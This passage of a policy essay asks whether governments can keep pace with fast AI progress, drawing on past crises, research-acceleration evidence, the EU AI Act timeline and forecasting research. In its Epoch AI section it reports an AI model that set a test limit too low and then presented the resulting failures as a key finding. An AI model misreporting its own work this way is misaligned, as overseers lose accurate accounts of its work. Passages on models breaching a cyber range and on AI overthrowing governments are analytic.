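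Their model for a ready-made treaty is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which states agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had been ready for years. The case shows the value of having a draft ready, but it fits the main argument poorly because governments adopted the amendment without a disaster to push them.

### What past crises left behind

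If crises build institutions, the major shocks of the past century should have produced some.

| Shock | What followed | Time taken | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street crash, October 1929 | Smoot-Hawley tariff in the United States | 8 months to become law | Congress began to reverse course in 1934 |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow | 10 months to enter service | Modernized several times, and outlived the Soviet Union |
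| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions on nuclear accidents | 5 months to adopt | Both still in force |
| Financial crash, September 2008 | Basel III standards on bank capital | 2 years and 3 months to publish | Widely adopted, with delays |
| WannaCry cyberattack, May 2017 | Reforms in Britain but little international change | – | – |
| Covid-19, an international emergency from January 2020 | Amended International Health Regulations | 4 years and 4 months to adopt | In force since September 2025, but the United States rejected them |
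| Covid-19 | WHO Pandemic Agreement | 5 years and 4 months to adopt | Not yet open for signature |

States acted fastest on measures that required them to give up the least. The hotline committed neither superpower to any policy, and people had proposed one before the missile crisis. Of the two Chernobyl conventions, one requires a state to tell others about an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other arranges for countries to help one another. Negotiators could finish them in months partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written guidelines on both subjects. Neither sets rules for running a reactor safely. States didn't adopt a convention on that until 1994, and it relies on them to review one another's reports.

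The Basel III rules required banks to hold more capital, the money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Under the previous standards, a bank with $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets needed only $2 billion of common equity, the strongest form of capital. Basel III raised this to $4.5 billion plus a buffer of $2.5 billion. The committee of supervisors that wrote the standards had existed since 1974, which supports Wilkinson and colleagues' advice to build institutions before a crisis.

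But the Basel standards are not a treaty, and countries have to put them into their own law. The committee did not agree on the last parts until 2017, and Britain later postponed its version to January 2027. Poorer countries affected by the crash had little influence on the new rules.

Covid-19 killed millions of people across almost every country, yet it has produced results much more slowly. The Pandemic Agreement took three years of talks. It passed in committee in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Negotiators had postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that come from studying them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, according to WHO (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify it before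 it enters into force.

Member states missed their first deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), and in May 2026 the World Health Assembly extended the talks by a year (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, *WHA79*, 2026). In September one of the agreement's architects warned about the effects of further delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). By November member states were still negotiating and had reaffirmed a target of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even if they meet it, more than seven years will have passed since WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency.

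The dispute is over what countries should get in return for sharing samples and genetic data. Poorer countries want guaranteed vaccines and drugs, because rich ones bought several times the vaccine they needed while others waited. Rich countries have agreed that 20 per cent of vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but they oppose requiring a contract for access to the data, which they think would slow research. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) adds that the United States has left WHO and is trading health aid for pathogen data in its own deals with individual countries.

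Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the poor international response to Covid-19 partly to WHO's lack of enforcement powers. Weak enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because the atomic energy agency also had no power to make states report accidents in 1986. The content of the agreements probably mattered more. A duty to report accidents requires little of states until one happens, whereas the pandemic annex would change who receives scarce vaccines and on what terms.

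States finished the amended health regulations sooner partly because they were changing existing rules, and such changes bind every member that does not opt out in time. The United States started the amendment process (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*) but rejected the result in July 2025 (New India Abroad, 2025).

WannaCry, a smaller shock, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a single day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain centralized its response to cyberattacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues found that the attack led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. They say the attack helped clarify that states should not attack hospitals and other critical infrastructure, though a UN group of experts had already developed similar norms in 2015.

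The Smoot-Hawley tariff shows how a plan prepared before a crisis can do harm. The House of Representatives passed the bill in May 1929, five months before the crash, mainly to help struggling farmers. A depression had begun by the time President Hoover signed it in June 1930, and several trading partners retaliated with their own tariffs. Economists generally blame falling incomes more than tariffs for the collapse of trade that followed, but few think the tariffs helped.

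These cases are too few and too famous to show how often a crisis leads to a new institution, but they suggest that crises speed up modest agreements when much of the preparatory work is already done. None of the shocks in the table gave an international body the power to compel states, which Dror and Bostrom think the gravest dangers require. The UN Security Council has some of that power, but states created it only after a world war that killed more than 50 million people, and the main victors gave themselves vetoes.

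### If the first disaster is too large

Waiting for a crisis carries the same risk as Dror's hope for a "contained" catastrophe. The size of that risk depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a million deaths would force serious reform and a billion would make it impossible. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster ten times rarer, only one in a thousand of the disasters large enough to force reform will be large enough to prevent it. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster only half as likely, one in eight will be. Accidents at chemical plants probably follow the first pattern, because the damage stays near the plant. A pathogen that spreads by itself may be closer to the second.

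Social harms raise the opposite problem, because there may never be a single event large enough to make major reform politically possible. If a million clerks lose their jobs over five years, in thousands of offices, the losses on any one day will be too small to force the legislature to act. Wilkinson and colleagues recognize that climate change has produced no adequate response despite the scale of the harm. For unemployment, governments would do better to act on gradual evidence, such as a sustained fall in hiring.

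Measures written in an emergency may also be badly designed. Drafting them beforehand leaves more time to debate them, but a draft can go out of date as easily as a law. A treaty written in 2024 that applied only to models costing over $100 million to train would have had the same flaw as SB 1047. Wilkinson and colleagues want optional parts and a way to amend the text. That would help if negotiators revised the draft regularly, but few governments are likely to assign their best diplomats to a treaty that nobody intends to sign yet.

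Finally, a government that dislikes regulation can always say that it is still gathering information. In the example above, preparing is worse than imposing strict rules at once if the chance that the government would act in time is below 23 per cent. Winter and Bullock accept that strict rules may become necessary, and Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach second-best, but neither proposal can force a reluctant government to use its powers.

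Laws that take effect under stated conditions are a partial remedy, because legislators can make the decision calmly, before a crisis. Somebody must still judge whether the conditions have been met, and companies with billions of dollars at stake will dispute the evidence. Legislators could give that judgement to an independent body and require it to publish its reasons, so that the public could at least see when a government was ignoring its own limits.

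## How fast and how abrupt the change would be

How long the change takes determines how much power governments need and how much they must prepare in advance. If it takes decades, legislatures can correct their mistakes along the way, which weakens the case for extraordinary powers. Most recent writing about very fast change concerns AI, so AI is the best test case.

### The argument for a century in a decade

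In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. As an illustration, they imagine everything after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first non-stop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929.

The argument compares two growth rates. Human research effort, meaning the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity, grows about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution, grows about 25-fold a year.

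The 25 is the product of two trends. Each year, running a model of a given ability gets about 10 times cheaper, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Ten times as many copies on each chip and 2.5 times as many chips make 25 times as many AI researchers. As evidence of the first trend, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the price of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and less than three years later a million from a better model cost about $0.04. The trend seems to have continued, since in September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that prices were falling 13-fold a year.

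Growth in AI effort would barely affect total effort until just before AI effort matched human effort, a point MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity. The table sets AI and human effort at 100 each in the year of parity and applies their growth rates forwards and backwards from that year.

| Years from parity | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 92 | 0.2 | 93 | Up 4% |
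| −1 | 96 | 4 | 100 | Up 8% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | Doubles |
| +1 | 104 | 2,500 | 2,604 | 13-fold |
| +2 | 108 | 62,500 | 62,608 | 24-fold |

Two years before parity, AI would be doing less than 0.2 per cent of the world's research, so anyone tracking total research effort would get almost no warning.

Progress would speed up less than effort, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require effort to rise at least 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. A cruder calculation gives a similar result. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, the next hundred years will take about 1,240 times this year's effort. Effort that doubles every year would come close to that total in ten years, adding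 up to 1,023 times the first year's.

To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. That is 2.5-fold a year, which growth in computing power would provide even if models stopped getting cheaper to run. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows 5-fold a year after parity. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the figure of 25, and showing that the trends are slowing does not refute it.

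Other assumptions matter more. AI has to become able to do almost all the thinking that research requires, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and perhaps well within one. Companies have to keep adding chips and electricity and use a large share of both for research. Abundant AI thinking has to make up for the parts of research that involve no thinking. The last assumption is that governments and companies don't agree to slow down.

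### What thinking cannot hurry

Suppose a fraction s of the time a project takes cannot be shortened, while the rest of the work becomes k times as fast. The whole project then becomes 1/(s + (1 − s)/k) times as fast, which cannot exceed 1/s. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those go on human trials, cutting the other four years to nothing would make development only 1.7 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, the part that cannot be shortened must take less than a tenth of the original time. The same limit applies to any thinking that AI cannot do. If people still had to do a fifth of the thinking, research could go at most five times as fast.

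MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers with almost unlimited help could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some trials with simulations. This is a reasonable but partial answer. If better design halved the six years of trials, the limit for drugs would rise from 1.7 to 3.3.

They also point out that progress is an average across fields, so great advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine. That may be enough to defend the claim about a century of progress, but it does little to show that there would be a phase jump. People whose medicine, food and housing had hardly changed would not be living in a new way, even if AI had proved many theorems.

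Construction is another constraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to become cheap as production grows, as solar panels did. The price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price fell by about 27 per cent with each doubling of capacity, but the roughly 17 doublings took almost half a century. Robots that built other robots could double their numbers much faster. People would have to help build the first ones, though, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start.

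Regulation can also hold back a technology, but unlike the other constraints, governments choose it. A state that requires long trials before a drug goes on sale is already steering how quickly the drug reaches patients, so the delay is a poor argument that governments don't need to steer change.

### The evidence from AI research

The speed-up should appear first in AI research, where companies have the strongest reason to use their own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 per cent in March to about 46 per cent in October 2026.

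Results vary widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Agents also need more help with longer tasks. Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

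The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80 per cent of the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

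Doubling the pace of AI development is still far from a tenfold acceleration of technology in general. The outcome depends on whether each improvement in AI leads to a larger one. Let r be the number of doublings in AI performance from one doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, the gains grow with each round. If r is 0.5, a first doubling leads to a further gain of 41 per cent, then 19 per cent, and the total never exceeds fourfold.

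MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates of r above 1, but give only about even odds that a software feedback loop would accelerate progress. The futurist Ramez Naam is more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. That implies an r of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, at which an initial doubling of performance would eventually lead to less than a 2.4-fold increase in total. If Naam is right, a sudden explosion driven by software is unlikely. The conservative scenario would be unaffected, because it includes no such loop, but it assumes parity.

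Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also has evidence that parity is further away than test scores suggest. Naam extrapolates from benchmarks that the best AI of 1 September should succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. The estimate from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The 12-minute estimate is compatible with a 46 per cent success rate on tasks of several hours if agents fail at many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing context. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI.

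Epoch AI ran a more direct test by giving models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements for human work. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models in the November round, and none met the standard for an employee. The tasks come from a single organization, but they include the planning and interpretation that parity would require.

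In mathematics, AI has advanced much more abruptly. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

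Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's caveat that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does, because companies care whether a method works and can gain a lot by persistently combining known ideas. That is plausible, but results in AI research are harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, whereas a new training method may look good in a small trial and fail in a large one that costs millions. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can overtake experts quickly where results are easy to check, and weaker evidence about other research.

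### From invention to daily life

A technology can advance quickly without changing much outside the laboratory. OpenAI remarked in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that daily life changed little after AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a computer has to be mistaken for a person in conversation.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect such delays to continue. Companies have to turn a model into a reliable product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations have to rearrange their work around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, safety rules slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and took decades to redesign their buildings and working methods around many small ones.

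Slow adoption would slow the social change caused by a burst of invention, without necessarily preventing a phase jump. Suppose inventions take 20 years to spread. At the usual pace, a century's worth of inventions would finish spreading after 120 years. If they all arrived within ten years and still took 20 to spread, they would finish after 30. Social change would then be four times as fast as usual, rather than ten times, and legislatures would have to deal with many more inventions at once.

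Employers can also adopt AI suddenly for a particular task. An employer who has to correct a third of an AI's work may save little by using it, but can hand over the whole task once the work is good enough. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because a model could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

AI is improving rapidly at paid work but still falls short of human professionals. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often human judges rate the result at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5 per cent at the index's release in October 2025 to 15.8 per cent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude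 Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for its new model. In most jobs, unlike freelance projects, workers learn as they go. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

Slow adoption mainly gives governments time to prepare for social harms such as job losses, since clerks keep their jobs until employers reorganize their offices. A catastrophe may not require any adoption. A single group could release an engineered virus while most hospitals were still using software from the 2010s. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, governments could have very little time to deal with the most dangerous inventions.

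### How far apart the forecasts are

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips, the feedback loop that Naam doubts. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

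The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

These forecasters do not represent expert opinion as a whole, and nobody can test their probabilities against a long record of similar events. Still, governments have reason to prepare now despite the forecasters' disagreement. Erdil's median is fourteen years away, but states will have spent at least seven years on a pandemic agreement that requires much less of them than controlling AI would. A 20 per cent chance of having three years or less is also too high to ignore. The forecasts provide much weaker support for any particular restriction, because one that makes sense before a 2028 explosion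 might be a serious mistake if full automation comes in 2040.

### Telling the views apart

Makrehchi takes a position between rupture and business as usual. He expects most effects of AI to resemble those of earlier technologies, which were rapid but governable, though he thinks a small share of outcomes could be extreme. He proposes five tests for telling which pattern AI is following.

| Test | Sign of continuity | Sign of rupture |
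|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Simple trends keep predicting AI's performance | Predictions fail abruptly in many fields |
| Self-improvement | People still oversee improvements | AI materially improves its own training without oversight |
| Governance | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Chips, energy and data still limit progress | These limits disappear |
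| Absorption | Jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

Two of these tests could give false reassurance. Growth of 25-fold a year follows a simple trend, so it would count as continuous under the forecasting test both before and after parity. Limits on resources do not rule out a century of progress in a decade, because the conservative scenario already assumes that power shortages have stopped training runs from growing.

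The self-improvement test is more useful, but it needs a scale instead of a yes or no answer. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led over 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, so it is not a rupture by Makrehchi's definition, but another year at a similar pace would probably make it one.

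Repeating METR's study would help settle the dispute over feedback. If the pace at leading companies rose from twice to four times the old rate while computing power grew no faster than before, Naam's estimate would look much too low. If the pace stayed at about twice the old rate, AI would look more like earlier tools that gave researchers a one-time boost in productivity. Companies would have to let METR publish the main evidence, but Anthropic has so far prevented this.

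The tests of parity to watch are those with no answer key, such as planning a study or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. If models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on most tasks, one of the best reasons for doubt would be gone. If they stalled just below that standard for a long time, the sceptics' case would be stronger, because people would still have to find and fix the remaining mistakes.

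Evidence about daily life would have to come from slower industries. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong if hospitals, builders and courts reorganized their work within two or three years of getting a capable product. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument would be much weaker if new drugs and power stations still took as long to develop and build several years after AI matched human researchers. The absorption test is the most direct measure of a phase jump, but by the time schools and labour markets are visibly overwhelmed, a government will no longer have enough time to prepare.

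## Whether governments can understand and decide in time

If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, governments will have to make grave decisions much faster than they do now. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine history running ten times as fast. The thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine whose captain wrongly believed that war had begun, would have less than an hour to dissuade him from launching a nuclear torpedo.

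During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy spent six days in secret discussion before announcing a blockade, and several of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course. The better leaders Dror wanted would not have made up for having so little time.

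Faster change is a problem because people still think, talk and learn at the same speed as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest imagining that the century takes its usual hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The illustration of a 31-hour crisis is misleading in one respect. Faster invention would not make diplomats write faster, so most crises would probably still last days or weeks, but they would happen more often and overlap. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's faster history, nuclear close calls happen more than once a year on average, instead of more than once a decade. A crisis gets shorter only when the weapons act faster, as happened when missiles that arrive in half an hour replaced bombers that took many hours.

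### A law that takes seven years

Legislation is much slower than crisis management. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, shows how long a complicated law can take even when most legislators want one. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
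|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the law | 21 April 2021 | – |
| Council, representing member states, settles its position | 6 December 2022 | 1 year 7 months |
| Council and Parliament reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 2 years 7 months |
| Law enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
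| Most other rules apply | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027, originally August 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside products apply | 2 August 2028, originally August 2027 | 7 years 3 months |

If change came at ten times the usual pace, thirty years' worth would happen in the three years it took to pass a law. A bill written for the technology of 1925 would take effect amid the technology of 1955, which included antibiotics, electronic computers and the hydrogen bomb. If a law took as long as the AI Act to apply in full, almost 73 years' worth of change would happen in that time.

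At today's pace of progress, AI similarly changed while the EU was still writing its AI Act. The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were. Less than a week before the Council settled its position, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which has no single use. The final law added a chapter on general-purpose models. A United Nations scientific panel has since estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, it grows between 35-fold and 512-fold in three years.

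Politicians caused only part of the delay. The law relies on technical standards that set out what companies must do in practice to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. European Parliament Research notes that the standards bodies missed both dates. They published the first standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. In June 2026 the parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone some of the obligations (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo objects that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only given itself more time.

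The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and this rule moved much faster. Negotiators agreed to it in May 2026, and it took effect on 2 December. Hardly anyone defended the practice, and the ban did not require engineers to agree on a standard first. Legislatures can therefore act within months on a narrow and obvious harm, but they are much slower to decide how hospitals, employers and police forces may use a technology that none of them fully understands.

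### Too early to know, too late to change

Acting faster would help only if governments knew what to do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. His example was an Edwardian royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

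Faster change makes this dilemma worse unless evidence also arrives faster. Suppose a product takes twenty years to become so widespread that removing it would cost too much, and researchers need eight years to establish that it causes cancer. The government then has twelve years to act. If the product spreads ten times as fast, it will reach that point in two years. Researchers will still need eight years because the cancers take time to appear, so the government will learn of the danger six years too late.

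The page introducing the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warns that policymakers need scientific evidence about AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma" and adds that governments that act too early may become stuck with weak or badly aimed rules.

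Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies and policies that they could easily correct once they discovered a mistake, because he did not think better prediction would solve the problem. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes something similar for government offices, with controls that tighten automatically when a stated warning sign appears and a review of the rules every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the scheme, and offices would need staff to carry out the reviews. But with a review every six months, the rules would have to keep up with only one or two doublings of AI's abilities at a time, compared with twelve or more for a seven-year law.

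The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a different limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under his law of requisite variety, a controller needs at least as many responses as there are kinds of disturbance to counter. Suppose D kinds of disturbance can occur, the controller has R responses, and the same response to two different disturbances always gives different results. Then there will be at least D/R different results, however well the controller chooses. A ministry with 4 responses to 12 kinds of disturbance will get at least 3 different results, even if it wants only one. If a burst of invention raises the number of kinds of disturbance to 120, the minimum becomes 30.

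Ashby's assumption doesn't hold for every policy. Unemployment pay works whatever destroyed the job, so one response can deal with many disturbances. A ban can reduce the number of disturbances, and letting local officials decide for themselves increases the number of responses, as Hayek's point about scattered knowledge suggests. Ashby's law is therefore mainly an argument against writing a separate national rule for each invention. It is a more serious problem for defence against engineered viruses, because a vaccine that stops one may be useless against the next.

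### How far ahead forecasters can see

A government that could foresee a technology's effects would escape Collingridge's dilemma. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing how well experts predict events, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for future events, and collected tens of thousands of forecasts. As a group, they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same odds, and worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends. Experts who combined many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

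Tetlock's later results were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers answered several hundred questions about world events. About an hour of training in probability and common errors of judgement made their forecasts roughly 10 per cent more accurate, and working in teams also helped. The best 2 per cent, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other volunteers predicted events 100 days away.

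However, most of these questions had an answer within a year. Tetlock has written that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier study fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. The Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, and its rules will not fully apply until 2028.

Superforecasters have also misjudged AI. In a tournament that Tetlock helped to run in 2022, they put the chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, while AI specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests. Governments would still benefit from hiring trained forecasters and tracking their accuracy, particularly to judge whether a danger is a few months away. But governments have no good reason to rely on anyone's forecast of how a technology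 will affect society in seven years.

### What happened to the best-prepared countries

Covid-19 was a better test of governments than any forecasting tournament, because experts had scored countries on their pandemic readiness shortly before it began. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second, but both then had more deaths per head than most other rich countries.

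Two disappointing cases prove little. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries and territories between January 2020 and September 2021. They estimated infections and deaths with a model that corrected for under-reporting. They adjusted the infection rates for differences a government can't easily change, such as altitude, season and population density, and adjusted the share of infected people who died for age, other illnesses and similar factors. They then looked for links between the adjusted figures and 12 preparedness indices, 7 measures of healthcare capacity and 10 social and political conditions.

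The preparedness indices had no meaningful association with either infections or the death rate among the infected. Countries where people had more trust in the government, or in one another, had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising every country to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 per cent for trust in government and about 40 per cent (uncertainty range 24 to 51 per cent) for trust between people. In middle-income and rich countries, more trusting populations also had higher vaccination rates. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* reports that mortality within that country was lower where average social trust was higher.

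These are correlations, and high-trust countries differ from others in many ways that are hard to measure. Bollyky and colleagues could not explain most of the variation in infection rates. They also adjusted for national income, which may have hidden part of the benefit of preparedness, since rich countries can afford more of it. In *BMJ Global Health*, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used excess deaths, adjusted for the age of each population, and found instead that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index tended to have lower mortality.

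Differences in record-keeping complicate such comparisons. According to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, better-prepared countries counted more of their infections and deaths. If two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, and one records 90 per cent of the deaths while the other records half, the first country's recorded death rate will be almost twice as high. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for this as well as they could, but their corrections depend on a model.

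The studies suggest that a score for laboratories, plans and laws is a poor guide to whether leaders will use them promptly and whether people will cooperate, though they do not show that preparation is useless. When infections double every three days, as they did in parts of Europe in March 2020, a government that waits a week to act faces an epidemic five times as large, even if its laboratories are good.

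Governments also did some things fast. A new vaccine usually takes years, but Britain authorized one on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Regulators examined results as they came in instead of waiting for a complete file, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This removed most of the waiting between stages, but researchers still had to wait until enough trial volunteers had caught the disease.

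### What governments can see of AI

Britain has built one of the most capable government bodies for understanding AI. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 with £100 million, tests leading models for dangerous abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built networks that were harder to attack, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

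The hardest test, Zero Energy, had stronger security than the others and no deliberately planted way in. In December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The models had their safeguards switched off. A well-staffed bank would also be a harder target, because nobody was actively defending the test network and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

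The institute could measure what the models were able to do soon after they appeared, which few governments could have managed three years earlier. It was much less successful at predicting the result. It had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026), and the speed of progress surprised it (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). The cyber security centre has told organizations to reassess their resilience now. Thousands of them will have to find the money and staff to do it, so responding to a new model now takes longer than it takes the government to find out what the model can do.

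Most of Europe has fewer resources for understanding AI than Britain. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 300 publications to judge whether the continent was ready for AI that matches people at most useful mental work. It concluded that Europe was not ready, partly because governments knew too little about the most advanced models. By an informed estimate, at least 300 people in the British institute and its parent ministry were working on AI policy or on understanding the technology. The EU's AI Office started with a budget of €46 million, less than half of the British institute's initial budget, although it covers a much larger area and has stronger enforcement powers. The office also hired more slowly and had no national security mandate. France had grouped existing bodies into a national institute, while Germany had no equivalent.

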